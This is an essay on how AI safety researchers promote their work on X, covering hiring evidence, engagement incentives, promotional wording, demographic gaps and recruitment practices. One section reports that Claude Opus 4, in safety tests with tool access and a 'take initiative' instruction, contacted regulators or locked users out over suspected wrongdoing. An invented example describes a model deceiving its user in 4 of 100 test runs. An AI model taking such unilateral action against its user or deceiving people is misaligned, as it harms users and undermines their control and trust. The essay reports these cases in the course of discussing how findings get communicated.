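The real advantage may be much smaller than that. At MATS, an effect as large as the one on economists' job offers would add only about 0.8 percentage points to an applicant's chance of getting a place. If a place were worth ten weeks of work to Ana, she should spend no more than about three hours on that gain, which is enough time to write a good thread about a finished paper. An hour a day on X for a year would make sense only if it helped her with more than a hundred such applications.

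Ana doesn't know how much posting really helps, though, so she acts on what she believes. If she goes by success stories, she may think posting is worth 20 points when it is worth one. She and Ben would then both post despite the drawbacks, and the mentor's choice would hardly change.

Once everyone posts, a plain announcement no longer stands out. Ana might then describe her result a little more strongly than Ben describes his. This takes almost no extra time, so little deters her except her honesty and the risk that someone will check.

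### Does promotion only move jobs around?

Ana and Ben are competing for one place, and posting can't create a second. After Qiu and colleagues released a working paper on their economics experiment in May 2024, critics similarly objected that the number of jobs is more or less fixed, so promoting some candidates must harm the rest. Roth reprints the team's reply in *Social media, job market outcomes, and ethics of field experiments* (2026).

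Their main answer is that the number of jobs employers manage to fill isn't fixed. Each employer gets more applicants than it can interview. It may interview only people who go elsewhere, leaving a post empty that someone it never interviewed would have taken. A quote-post describing what a candidate works on could help employers choose better whom to interview.

Now suppose Ana and Ben's game has two places, each worth 10, and two mentors who each have time to interview one person. Ana's work suits one mentor and Ben's suits the other, but the mentors can't tell this from the applications, so they pick at random. Half the time they both interview the same person, who can accept only one place, and the other place stays empty. If both candidates post about their work, each mentor interviews the right person and both places fill.

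| | Both stay quiet | Only Ana posts | Both post |
|---|---|---|---|
| One place | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 6, Ben 3 | Ana 4, Ben 4 |
| Two places, one interview per mentor | Ana 7.5, Ben 7.5 | Ana 9, Ben 5 | Ana 9, Ben 9 |

With two places, each person still does better by posting, whatever the other does, but now both gain if both post. The critics still have a point, because when only Ana posts, Ben's chance of a place falls from 75 to 50 per cent and the mentors fill no more places on average than before. Everyone gains only if everyone posts, but the experimenters promoted about half of their candidates.

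The experiment can't show how much of the gain came at other people's expense. It measured the gap between promoted and unpromoted candidates, and a gap of one flyout could come from new flyouts, flyouts that would otherwise have gone to someone else, or both.

The team's best evidence that jobs go unfilled comes from medicine. In 2024, the American program that matches new doctors with hospital training posts had 44,853 applicants for 38,494 positions, yet 2,510 positions went unfilled. Economics has a "scramble" each March for leftover jobs and candidates. The team also compares the 3,608 jobs listed on the main economics job site in 2022–2023 with the 1,386 PhD students and postdocs who applied through it. That comparison probably makes jobs look more plentiful than they were, since the team had invited almost twice as many candidates to join its experiment. Rousseau, whose commentary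 appears on Market Design, notes that the American Economic Association doesn't count how many posts stay empty.

He also mentions that each December the association lets each candidate send a message to two departments saying they would like an interview. The limit stops candidates from competing to send more messages. It also makes each message informative, because the department knows the candidate could send only one other. X has no such limit, so a department learns very little from a candidate's tenth post of the month.

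Large AI safety fellowships are closer to the version with one place. They have many applicants for each place, so whatever one applicant gains by posting probably comes mostly at the expense of other applicants, unless the post helps a mentor find someone who suits the project better. The version with two places better describes employers looking for rare kinds of people, such as the leaders who told 80,000 Hours that they had trouble finding good chiefs of staff. A post might help such an employer fill a job that would otherwise stay open, but it would have to say something specific about what the person can do.

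### What likes teach people to write

Researchers also choose how to word their posts, and they can see within minutes how many likes each one gets. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, examined whether this feedback teaches people to express outrage. They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people who had tweeted about either a controversial Supreme Court nomination or an airline's violent removal of a passenger. They used a program they had trained on 26,000 tweets to identify which of the 12.7 million expressed outrage.

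When a person's outraged tweets got twice the usual number of likes and shares, that person expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. The correlation is small, and the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't infer a cause from it, even after adjusting for things like how often people tweeted and how many followers they had.

They therefore ran two experiments, each with 120 people, on an imitation of Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as they could. On the first choice, before receiving any likes, people who had seen mostly outraged tweets picked an outraged one by about five to one, while those who had seen only neutral tweets picked a neutral one by less than two to one.

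In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants chose them more often over time. In the second, participants who had seen the neutral network got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those. The experiments are causal evidence that likes affect what people post, because the researchers controlled the likes and assigned people to networks at random. The second is mildly encouraging for AI safety, because a researcher whose followers reward careful posts may learn to write carefully. But the participants chose between ready-made political tweets and had a reason to seek likes, while a scientist describing her own experiment has other reasons to choose her words.

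Likes also seem to affect how soon people post again. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* reports that behaviour in four large datasets fits models of how animals learn from rewards. It also includes an experiment in which changing the rate of rewards changed how long people waited before posting.

How many likes a post gets depends partly on how many people see it, and X's feed favours posts it predicts readers will react to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how this affected the feed's tone. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order.

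The next table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations (the typical spread of the ratings).

| What participants rated | Difference in the algorithm's tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anxiety the author expressed, all tweets | +0.23 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
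| Whether they wanted to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether they wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet chosen by the algorithm would express more anger than one of the latest tweets about 63 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent if both were political. Each participant rated both sets of tweets, so these results aren't just correlational. They show how the ranking changed people's feeds at one moment, under an algorithm the company has since replaced. The study didn't test whether people wrote differently in response, though Milli and colleagues point out that the long-term effect could be larger if they did.

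The result for anxiety may matter more for safety research than the one for anger, since a finding about a dangerous model is more likely to worry people than to enrage them. Nobody seems to have tested whether the feed also favours alarming threads about AI papers. Posts about science may well be calmer than posts about politics. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter and news coverage of 20.9 million papers published between 2012 and 2019, and found that tweets about papers were mostly neutral in tone.

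A feed doesn't have to favour strong emotion. In one experiment, researchers compared a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly (described in Northwestern University, 2026). The third exposed people to less toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment.

### Promotional words in scientific papers

Scientists also use promotional language outside social media. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues counted promotional words in 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* for their 2025 paper, *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations and public attention*. The average abstract contained about one and a half of the 139 words on their list, which included "unprecedented", "incredible" and "alarming".

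About two more promotional words in an abstract predicted 9 to 14 per cent more citations a year, depending on what the researchers adjusted for. Without any adjustments, they also predicted about 12 per cent more mentions on Twitter. These are correlations, and the team hadn't registered its analysis in advance. A scientist who has made an unprecedented discovery will probably say so and will also get more citations. The team adjusted for the journal, year, broad field and number of authors, but it couldn't adjust for how good each paper was. Promotional wording on its own explained only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in citations. Every paper had been accepted by one of three very selective journals, so the study can't show whether the same words help or harm a paper that editors are still considering.

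Stavrova and colleagues summarise some related research. An analysis of more than 11,500 biomedical grant applications found that those with more promotional language were more likely to get funding. This is another correlation, but funding decisions directly affect careers. Other studies have found that readers trust scientific claims less when the writer expresses uncertainty, which may explain why writers drop words like "might" and "in some cases". One group of researchers also compared the abstracts of psychiatric trials with the full papers and found exaggerated claims in 30 per cent of the abstracts.

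Promotional language didn't seem to help women catch up with men. If anything, men who used more of it gained more citations and media mentions than women who did. In the economics experiment, women received more offers when someone else shared their papers. These results come from different fields and only the experiment was randomised, but they suggest that women may do better by asking a colleague to share their work than by praising it more strongly themselves.

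### Three openings for one result

An invented example shows how a researcher can drift into overstating a result. She builds a test that gives a model a strong reason to deceive its user and runs it 100 times. The model deceives the user in 4 of the runs. She could open her thread in several ways:

| Opening | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "In a test we designed to tempt it, the model deceived its user in 4 of 100 runs." | How uncertain the 4 per cent is, and whether she tried other tests |
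| "We caught a leading AI model deceiving its user." | Also the 96 runs without deception, and the fact that she designed the situation |
| "AI models have learned to lie to us." | Also the fact that she tested only one model, and did not study how it came to do this |

Even the most careful opening leaves out something readers need to know, because it is hard to fit everything into one post. With 4 deceptive runs out of only 100, the true rate in this test could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 per cent. If she also ran 19 other versions of the test 100 times each and none produced any deception, the overall rate was 4 in 2,000, or 0.2 per cent.

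A researcher who opens a thread with "We caught a leading AI model deceiving its user" is arguably being accurate, but many readers will picture a real customer rather than a test. She might arrive at that opening just by cutting words after a colleague tells her that her first draft reads like an abstract. She may explain the test properly in the fourth post, but most people see only the opening. Someone with a larger account may then quote-post the thread and add that AI models have learned to lie to us.

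Companies that sell models are tempted to do the opposite. A company could describe the same result as "Our model stayed honest in 96 per cent of runs, even under pressure" without saying what happened in the other 4 per cent.

She could instead write: "When we gave a model a strong reason to deceive its user, it did so in 4 of 100 runs. We don't know how often this happens in normal use." This fits in one post but will probably spread less than the claim about lying. That may not hurt her career much, because the specialists who might hire her can open the paper and see the 4 per cent, and Rousseau warns that recruiters can hold excessive self-promotion against a candidate. The quote-posts that helped economists were also fairly bland. A stronger claim may be more useful to someone who wants to become a commentator, whose audience is much less likely to check the paper.

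### Sam Bowman's deleted post

A reader can also come away with a much stronger claim than the author intended. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document about the model's safety tests. In some tests, the model's user was doing something seriously wrong. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described the results on X. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities, press*, he wrote that if the model thought someone was doing something "egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial, it would contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the person out of their systems.

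The system card was more specific about when this happened. The conditions disappeared as the claim spread:

| Who described the behaviour | Conditions they gave |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the system card | Egregious wrongdoing by the user, access to a command line (which lets the model run commands on a computer) and an instruction such as "take initiative" |
| Bowman, in his first post | The model thinks the user is doing something egregiously immoral |
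| Ben Hyak, a start-up founder, replying on X | The model detects the user doing something illegal |

Hyak also wrote that the model would call the police and that he would never let it use his computer. Other developers accused Anthropic of building a surveillance tool. VentureBeat at first called the behaviour a "feature" but later corrected this, because Anthropic hadn't designed the model to do it.

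Bowman deleted the post, saying people were taking it out of context. His new version mentioned the unusual instructions and the unlimited access to tools. He added that this wasn't a new feature and that it was "not possible in normal usage". VentureBeat reports that the new version did not reassure the critics.

Bowman had no obvious reason to frighten his own employer's customers, and the episode harmed Anthropic's reputation. He seems to have left the conditions out of a sentence that made sense to him and to colleagues who knew the tests. Strangers then read that sentence without the rest of his thread. Readers also tend to overestimate how strongly a writer feels. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* that people saw more outrage in tweets than the writers said they had felt, especially people who spent a lot of time on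 social media to learn about politics. An assessor who finds an alarming post by a job applicant shouldn't assume that the applicant was trying to attract attention.

The reaction was also unfair to Anthropic in one respect. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude 4 You* that people quickly got models from OpenAI and xAI to do much the same thing. Anthropic got the criticism because it had run the tests and published the results. Mowshowitz also blames people who are hostile to AI safety and wanted to damage Anthropic, but this is his reading of their motives.

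Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, worried that other companies would respond to the backlash by disclosing less. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card the month before, and Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. The backlash can't have caused either decision, since both came before it, but it gave companies that already preferred to say little another reason to do so. Safety researchers outside the labs rely on these documents, so they have a practical interest in not exaggerating what they find there.

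### Should researchers use X at all?

Some people in AI safety advise alignment researchers to stay off X altogether. They worry that constantly reading short, combative posts and checking for approval makes a person's own thoughts shorter, vaguer and more concerned with status, and this worries them more than the time spent. They think alignment researchers would lose the most because their work depends on careful thinking.

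Half an hour a day on social media also takes up about four and a half working weeks a year. Researchers whose work goes viral may spend far more than that correcting hostile or careless readings of it, and a professional communicator could probably do that better.

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether X damages researchers' thinking. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* found that people reported more outrage, by 0.19 standard deviations, when they had been using Twitter. The study compared each person with themselves at other times, so the result isn't just due to angrier people using Twitter. But it is still a correlation, and people may open Twitter because they are already angry about the news. The study also measured mood rather than thinking, and a researcher can be annoyed for an hour and still design a good experiment.

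Wei experienced both the benefits and the harm. He started posting regularly in 2022 because he had come to think a good researcher must also communicate ideas and persuade others to engage with them, and he saw Twitter as the main place for this in AI. But after more than a year of logging his likes and followers, he concluded that he had fallen for a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

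Wei, who tracked his tweets in a spreadsheet, noticed that he was filling his free moments with ideas for jokes and clever tweets that would get a lot of likes, even though his jokes brought in few followers. He stayed on X but decided to stop tracking his tweets, pay less attention to the numbers and concentrate on posting insightful things. Wei is only one person, and people who never look at their numbers may not have the same problem, though X shows the likes under every post.

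There is better evidence that posting spreads research. Yang and colleagues found that Twitter users shared 27.5 per cent of the papers in the dataset, while news outlets covered 3.3 per cent. Twitter coverage also favoured prestigious universities less. The top 50 universities produced about 21 per cent of the papers and received 43 per cent of the news coverage, but 31 per cent of the Twitter coverage. This should encourage researchers at little-known universities, although a paper counted as covered even if very few people saw the tweet.

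Scientists who tweet also often promote other people's work. Yang and colleagues identified 477,000 such scientists and found that more than three quarters of their tweets about papers concerned research from other universities. These scientists were more highly cited than others in their field and cohort, and those with the most followers were cited the most. This is only a correlation, and the data end in 2019, before Musk bought Twitter and changed the feed.

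One compromise is to think and write elsewhere and use X only to post the finished thread. Even people who want researchers off the platform tend to find this less harmful, because it avoids most of the quick exchange of replies and approval. Senior colleagues can still share the thread, which is what helped the economists. Researchers who do this will miss some of the conversations through which Wei says people meet collaborators. That is probably acceptable for someone who spends the day on experiments, but less so for someone who works on policy and needs to know what officials and journalists are arguing about that week.

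## Researchers who post little or nothing

Some safety researchers never post. One may publish good papers without mentioning them on X, while another may work on something their employer won't let them describe. Their profiles look equally empty, but only the first has public work to show a prospective employer. Nobody seems to have counted how many people in AI safety are in either position, so most of the evidence about quiet researchers comes from universities.

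### Who promotes their own papers

Peng, Teplitskiy and colleagues collected 23 million tweets about 2.8 million research papers by 3.5 million authors for *The Gender Gap in Scholarly Self-Promotion on Social Media* (2022). *Nature Communications* published the study in 2025, but the tweets date from 2013 to 2018, according to WIA Report's *Women Scientists Are Less Likely to Promote Their Research Online*.

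Women were about 28 per cent less likely than men to tweet about their own papers, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as field and institution. The gap grew over the six years studied, and women's lower use of Twitter didn't explain it. It was widest among productive women at top-ranked institutions who published in leading journals. An employer who mainly notices people who promote themselves would therefore be most likely to miss women with very strong records.

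Authors who promoted a paper tended to get more tweets about it, but the difference was smaller for women. These are associations, so they don't prove that a woman who started posting would gain less than a man who did the same.

*Using social media to promote academic research* found no sign that papers with more women among their authors were shared less on Twitter. Papers by a single male author were the least likely to be shared. This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues, because the study measured sharing by anyone, and co-authors or admirers can tweet about a paper whose author doesn't. It may also have covered fields where the differences between men and women are smaller.

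### Why people stay quiet

*We Need More Than Awareness*, a survey of 3,111 academics in the United States, asked why the gap persists. It found that men were more likely than women to say they didn't promote their papers on social media because they doubted it was useful or thought their audience wasn't there. Women were more likely to see benefits such as recognition and new contacts, but they also expected more harassment, damage to their credibility and pressure on their time. Telling women who don't post that it would help their careers may therefore add little to what they already believe.

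In an experiment within the survey, the researchers told some participants about the gender gap. Men who learned of it became less willing to promote their next paper on social media, while women's intentions hardly changed. Telling people about the gap might therefore shrink it, but only because men would post less. A fellowship that warned its participants could end up with fewer threads overall, with no increase from women. But the experiment measured what people said they would do, and they may act differently when they have a paper to announce.

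Language wasn't among the reasons in the survey's summary, which is unsurprising because the respondents were academics working in the US. It probably matters more elsewhere, because most public discussion of AI safety is in English. Someone who reads technical English easily may need an hour to write a post that a native speaker writes in ten minutes, and may worry about sounding blunt in a quick argument. X is also blocked in mainland China. No one seems to have measured how much language keeps safety researchers from posting.

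Other people don't have time to post. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer trying to move into AI safety, spent six months treating her paid work like a side project while she volunteered for two organisations. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), she reports that people repeatedly advised her to write in public as well. She thought this made sense for someone seeking a communications job, but was less sure it did for an operations specialist.

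Karen Maria Alston, who was making a similar move, asked in a reply whether the field selects people who can afford a long period of uncertainty over those who would contribute most. One of her own career mentors was leaving because she needed an income. Neither Marais nor Alston is a researcher, but an aspiring researcher with rent to pay has the same problem. Posting takes time, and people with few savings have good reason to spend that time on paid work or on finishing a paper.

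### What employers forbid

Some researchers post little or nothing because their job requires it. AI companies have tightened control over what their staff say in public, but they don't appear to publish their rules for personal accounts. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a lab researcher with an empty profile dislikes X, has nothing to announce or would get into trouble for posting.

The rules for government researchers are easier to find. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the civil service, and its advert for the *Misuse Red Team*, which tests the safeguards on AI models, refers applicants to the Civil Service Code. The Cabinet Office's *Social media guidance for civil servants* (2014) explains how the code applies online, including to personal accounts outside working hours. Civil servants must not disclose official information without authority. They need authorisation to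 comment on government policy and should avoid politically controversial subjects. Breaking these rules can lead to dismissal. The guidance is old, and departments can add their own rules.

Under this guidance, a researcher at the institute could probably post a thread about a paper the institute had already published, but would take a serious risk by writing that ministers were wrong to delay a law on AI. Turner criticised Google's Pentagon deal on X while still working for Google DeepMind. A civil servant who publicly criticised their department in this way could expect disciplinary action.

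The Cabinet Office encourages officials to use social media to consult people and explain their work. The institute's advert also offers researchers "opportunities to publish and collaborate externally", and they can take their publication record to their next job.

*New rules on officials speaking in public will have 'chilling effect'* (Markson, 2025) reported in June that internal government guidance banned mid-ranking and senior officials from speaking at events that had question-and-answer sessions or that journalists were likely to attend. A strict reading would have ruled out most conference talks, because they end with questions. According to *Good policymaking requires open dialogue* (Chaytor, 2025), the Science Media Centre and the Campaign for Science & Engineering were among the organisations that objected.

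The Institute for Government, a think tank, wrote to the head of the civil service in July and received a reply in October (*An exchange of letters between the IfG and the government*). The minister for the Cabinet Office then said it was important for civil servants to speak publicly about matters they are responsible for, according to Markson (2025), *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public*. It isn't clear whether the restrictions on public speaking affected any talks by AI Security Institute researchers, or how many.

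### Equal effort, unequal audience

Researchers who post won't all get the same response. Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Discrimination in the Formation of Academic Networks*, tested this on economists who used Twitter. They created 80 fictional accounts for economics PhD students, used them to follow 6,920 real users, and counted how many followed back.

In their 2023 working paper, Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna explain how they made the student profiles comparable. They generated each face with AI and changed only the gender or skin tone. They avoided first names that are especially common among Black or white Americans. Each profile named either a top-ranked or a lower-ranked university. Each account reposted a few items from economics journals, then followed about 100 people chosen at random, who usually received a notification showing the student's photo.

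| Fictional student | Share of users who followed back |
|---|---|
| White woman, top-ranked university | 23.9% |
| White man, top-ranked university | 18.7% |
| Black man, top-ranked university | 16.7% |
| White man, lower-ranked university | 16.4% |
| Black man, lower-ranked university | 14.4% |

In the American Economic Association's *Bias in academic networking* (2025), white women at top-ranked universities had the highest follow-back rate and Black men at lower-ranked universities had the lowest. At those rates, a woman in the first group who followed 1,000 economists would gain about 239 followers, and a man in the second would gain about 144. Black men at top-ranked universities were followed back about as often as white men at lower-ranked ones, so for them the prestigious university only made up for the difference in race.

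Users were 12 per cent more likely to follow back white students than Black ones, 21 per cent more likely to follow back students from top-ranked universities, and 25 per cent more likely to follow back women than men. About 15 per cent of the users followed an organisation concerned with the lack of diversity in economics. On average, this group showed no racial bias, but it favoured students from top-ranked universities even more than other users did. Users with large followings behaved much like those with small ones.

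The result for women is hard to interpret. Some users may have wanted to support women in a profession that has often treated them badly. Others may have been looking for social contact, and the preference for women was stronger among male users. Followers looking for social contact may not help a woman's career. The result suggests that, at least in economics, the reluctance Peng and colleagues found among women to promote their papers has little to do with difficulty attracting followers.

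Following someone back takes one click, and Ajzenman and colleagues think the gaps could be larger when helping someone takes more effort, as when a professor agrees to supervise them. That is plausible, but a professor choosing a student has far more information than a photo and a line of text. The fictional students had no research to show, whereas a real newcomer can win followers with a good paper. The experiment also covered one academic field and ran in the summer of 2022, before Musk bought Twitter. Under the settings that X published in 2026, a missed follow-back would be a slightly bigger loss than one follower, because the feed gives extra weight to likely replies between people who follow each other.

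Economists' real accounts show similar differences by race and university. The median white user had 582 followers and the median non-white user about 371. Academics at the ten top-ranked American universities had a median of 1,224 followers, compared with 558 for academics elsewhere. Men and women had similar numbers. Many things besides discrimination could produce these gaps, including age, seniority and number of publications.

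### What silence costs

A researcher who publishes but doesn't post loses much less than one who can do neither. Nobody has measured these losses in AI safety, so the next table is a judgement based on the evidence about hiring and grants.

| Stage | Publishes but doesn't post | Can't publish or post |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing about jobs and collaborators | Misses some that people mention on X | The same, though colleagues may pass on news |
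| Catching a recruiter's or funder's eye | May lose out, because they might not come across the papers | Loses out badly, except with people who have worked with them |
| Written application | Loses little, because they can attach the papers | Has to rely on a reference and a list of jobs |
| Work test and interview | Loses almost nothing | Loses little, but can't discuss past projects freely |
| Promotion by a current employer | Loses almost nothing | Loses almost nothing |
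| Invitations to speak | Loses some, mainly where hosts want an audience | Loses most of them |

Posting little or nothing hurts researchers' careers least while they stay at one organisation. A manager at a frontier lab choosing someone to lead a project can read the candidates' code and internal reports, and has probably sat in meetings with them for a year, so a follower count adds no useful information. Not posting matters more if a researcher wants to leave. Even then, a former colleague at METR or Redwood can vouch for them, and people move between these organisations often enough that many lab researchers will know someone at the one they want to join.

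Outsiders don't have that protection. A physicist in São Paulo might teach herself interpretability without posting or ever meeting anyone in the field. She could do well on any work test, but to be given one, she has to find the opening or someone has to find her. She needs other ways into the field much more than a quiet researcher at a lab does.

A following may matter more for speaking invitations than for jobs. *Description of the Novel Networking, Open Discussion, Engagement, and Self-Promotion (NODES) Framework* reports that women doctors are less likely than men to say that social media brought them a speaking engagement, and suggests that this may be because women researchers have fewer followers and get less engagement. This evidence is self-reported and comes from medicine.

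### Fellowships and mentors

A fellowship can replace much of what a following offers, because it introduces a newcomer to someone who has a reputation. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni and received 123 responses. When explaining how the programme had helped them, 32 alumni named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A bigger audience wasn't one of the listed reasons, although six people gave other reasons.

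The survey overstates the programme's success, because alumni chose whether to answer and MATS says that those who did were disproportionately engaged and successful. For example, if 50 of 100 alumni found jobs in AI safety, and 30 of those 50 answered but only 10 of the others did, the survey would show a success rate of 75 per cent instead of 50. MATS's figures for where its alumni work are also inconsistent. Its table shows at least 83 per cent of the respondents in each cohort at an AI safety organisation, but in its commentary it gives a figure of 50 to 80 per cent or more. Alumni also can't know what jobs they would have found without MATS.

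Applicants don't need followers to get in. In 2026 MATS scored applicants on the empirical track with this formula:

**Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills**

MATS scores technical execution as a weighted combination of machine learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. Follower counts aren't part of any of these scores. Applicants keep their full score for research skills if their experience is directly relevant to the projects they applied for, but MATS multiplies that score by 0.85 if their experience is in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it is distant.

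An applicant from a distant field who scores 80 out of 100 on everything gets 24 points for experience (half of 80, times 0.60 for the distant field), 28 for technical execution and 12 for soft skills, for a total of 64. Someone with directly relevant experience who scores 65 on everything gets 65 and ranks higher. The rule is defensible, since mentors have about three months and need people who can start quickly. But it favours people who have already found a way to do safety research, often because they knew somebody who would work with them.

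The advantage can carry over to the next application. One AI Security Institute job advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, lists earlier mentorship or training in technical AI safety, "such as through the MATS program", among the experience the institute is looking for. Fellowships also exclude people who can't move for months at a time. Marais raised this problem when someone told her about a new residency for generalists.

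### Emails, forum posts and referrals

Researchers can send a specific cold email without having any contacts. Ziegler wrote to Amodei, and Tyler got Lambert's attention with an email and some relevant blog posts. The sender needs to know whose work is close to their own, but papers usually list their authors' email addresses.

Cold emails are still open to prejudice because they show the sender's name and often their university, as the fictional profiles did. Ajzenman and colleagues cite experiments in which Milkman and others emailed professors to study discrimination against prospective graduate students. A sender who can't rely on a famous university should probably put their best result in the first two lines, so that the reader sees the work before judging the person.

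Forum posts suit people who like writing but dislike X. A careful post on LessWrong can attract readers through votes even if its author has no subscribers. Authors can also use a pseudonym, which helps anyone worried about harassment. Several people who replied to Marais used one. But a pseudonymous post counts towards a job only if its author tells the employer who wrote it. Writing forum posts also takes good English and a lot of spare time, and the forums' voting and membership rules slightly favour insiders.

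Some good candidates would do better not to write at all. Ben West, who wanted to hire generalists for AI safety work, shared Marais's doubts about the advice to write publicly. He thought applicants should show that they are already good at the work they want to do, which seldom requires a blog post. For a research engineer, that could mean fixing a bug in an evaluation library the employer uses, since the employer can check the fix even if the engineer has no followers.

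Referrals most directly favour people with contacts. West listed several ways to tell applicants that he wanted highly skilled generalists. One was to ask people he knew well to recommend someone, because they would judge skill much as he would. He admitted that this meant not hiring from outside his circle. Mark Aiken, another commenter, replied that if everyone does this, the same people move between the same organisations and the field doesn't grow.

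Government hiring can have a similar bias. In 2024 the AI Security Institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, that the experts it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. According to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), published by the Commission, it let the institute appoint a small number of people without the usual fair and open competition, and later expanded the scheme.

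Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. A well-connected researcher who never posts would lose nothing under this scheme, but someone the institute had never heard of might not hear about the job. The institute also advertises jobs publicly. Its misuse team's advert, which closed at the end of September 2026, lists a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders, none of which requires a following.

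### A senior colleague's post

Researchers who rarely post can still reach an audience if someone else shares their work. Candidates in the economics experiment didn't need an account, because the research team posted their papers for them. Qiu and colleagues found no significant increase in how much promoted candidates tweeted after the quote-posts, so the extra flyouts can't easily be explained by candidates becoming more active online.

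The evidence from AI is weaker. Qiu and colleagues cite an observational study of AI and machine learning papers, which found that papers endorsed by influential Twitter accounts had two to three times the median citations of a comparison group over five years. Influential people may pick papers that would have been cited often anyway. In a biology experiment, papers promoted by science communicators received 12 per cent more citations over three years, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

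Outside the experiment, this route depends on contacts more than the others do. The researchers assigned the economists a promoter. A student whose supervisor has 10,000 relevant followers can easily ask the supervisor for the same favour. The physicist in São Paulo has no such contact, but she could email a researcher whose method she has extended and ask for comments on her draft. If the researcher likes the paper, it is reasonable to ask them to share it.

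### What employers and funders can do

To find researchers who post little, employers have to read their work. If they screened by follower count instead, they would partly be selecting for university, even if the number seemed neutral to them. Among economists, the median follower count is 1,224 at the ten top-ranked universities and 558 elsewhere. A department that considered only economists with at least 1,000 followers would therefore keep more than half of those at the top ten and exclude more than half of the rest.

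Similarly, researchers behind the gender study think universities, funders and hiring committees should consider the hidden drawbacks of relying on engagement figures. In the University of Michigan's *Fewer women amplify their scientific voices online*, Misha Teplitskiy notes that citations and media mentions already influence hiring and promotion, and that differences in self-promotion may affect both.

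Reading applicants' work takes time, but ten minutes for each person would find many of the strong applicants whom a follower filter misses. Employers can make the reading more useful by asking everyone for one piece of work relevant to the job, including private work that they can safely share. That helps people whose employers don't let them publish, as well as those who didn't know they were expected to have a blog. West warned that asking for people who have already done a particular task excludes those who could do it but haven't had the chance. A work test avoids this, and so does paying someone for a small project, which Aiken suggested for jobs in communications, recruitment and operations. He offered no results from trying it, but it would at least pay people like Marais for work they now do for free.

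There is stronger evidence for marking work without names. Ajzenman and colleagues cite Huber and colleagues (2022), who showed reviewers the same paper with different author names. Reviewers who saw a Nobel laureate's name were more likely to recommend publication than those who saw an early-career researcher's. A name that markers recognise from X might similarly raise the marks on a work test, although no one seems to have tested this.

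Removing names from a work test takes an administrator a few minutes. It works less well for published papers, which a specialist may recognise or find with one search, and it is impossible for references, because the reader needs to know who wrote them and whom they describe. An organisation could mark the tests before opening the references, then use the references to choose among people who have already shown they can do the work.

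Employers and funders could also promote the work of researchers who post little. Qiu and colleagues propose that the American Economic Association run an account for job market papers and match each paper with a well-followed economist in the same field. A safety fellowship could do the same with its own mentors. In the experiment, 80 of the 251 economists the team invited agreed to take part. If a similar share of MATS's 100 or so mentors agreed, and each shared three fellows' papers, they would cover about 100 of its 120 fellows.

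Such a scheme should include every fellow with a finished paper, unless they opt out. If fellows had to ask, it would mostly help those who are already comfortable with self-promotion. The benefits might still be uneven, since economists from top-30 universities gained the most, and some of what the fellows gained might be lost by applicants outside the programme. Funders could do more for those outsiders by sharing papers by independent researchers they have supported, who have no institution to do this for them.

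Researchers should have the final say on whether a colleague posts about their paper. Someone who left X after months of abuse may not want a colleague with 20,000 followers to post about their work, since even a kind post could attract the same abusers. The colleague could instead send the paper to three people who are hiring, with a sentence about why it is good.
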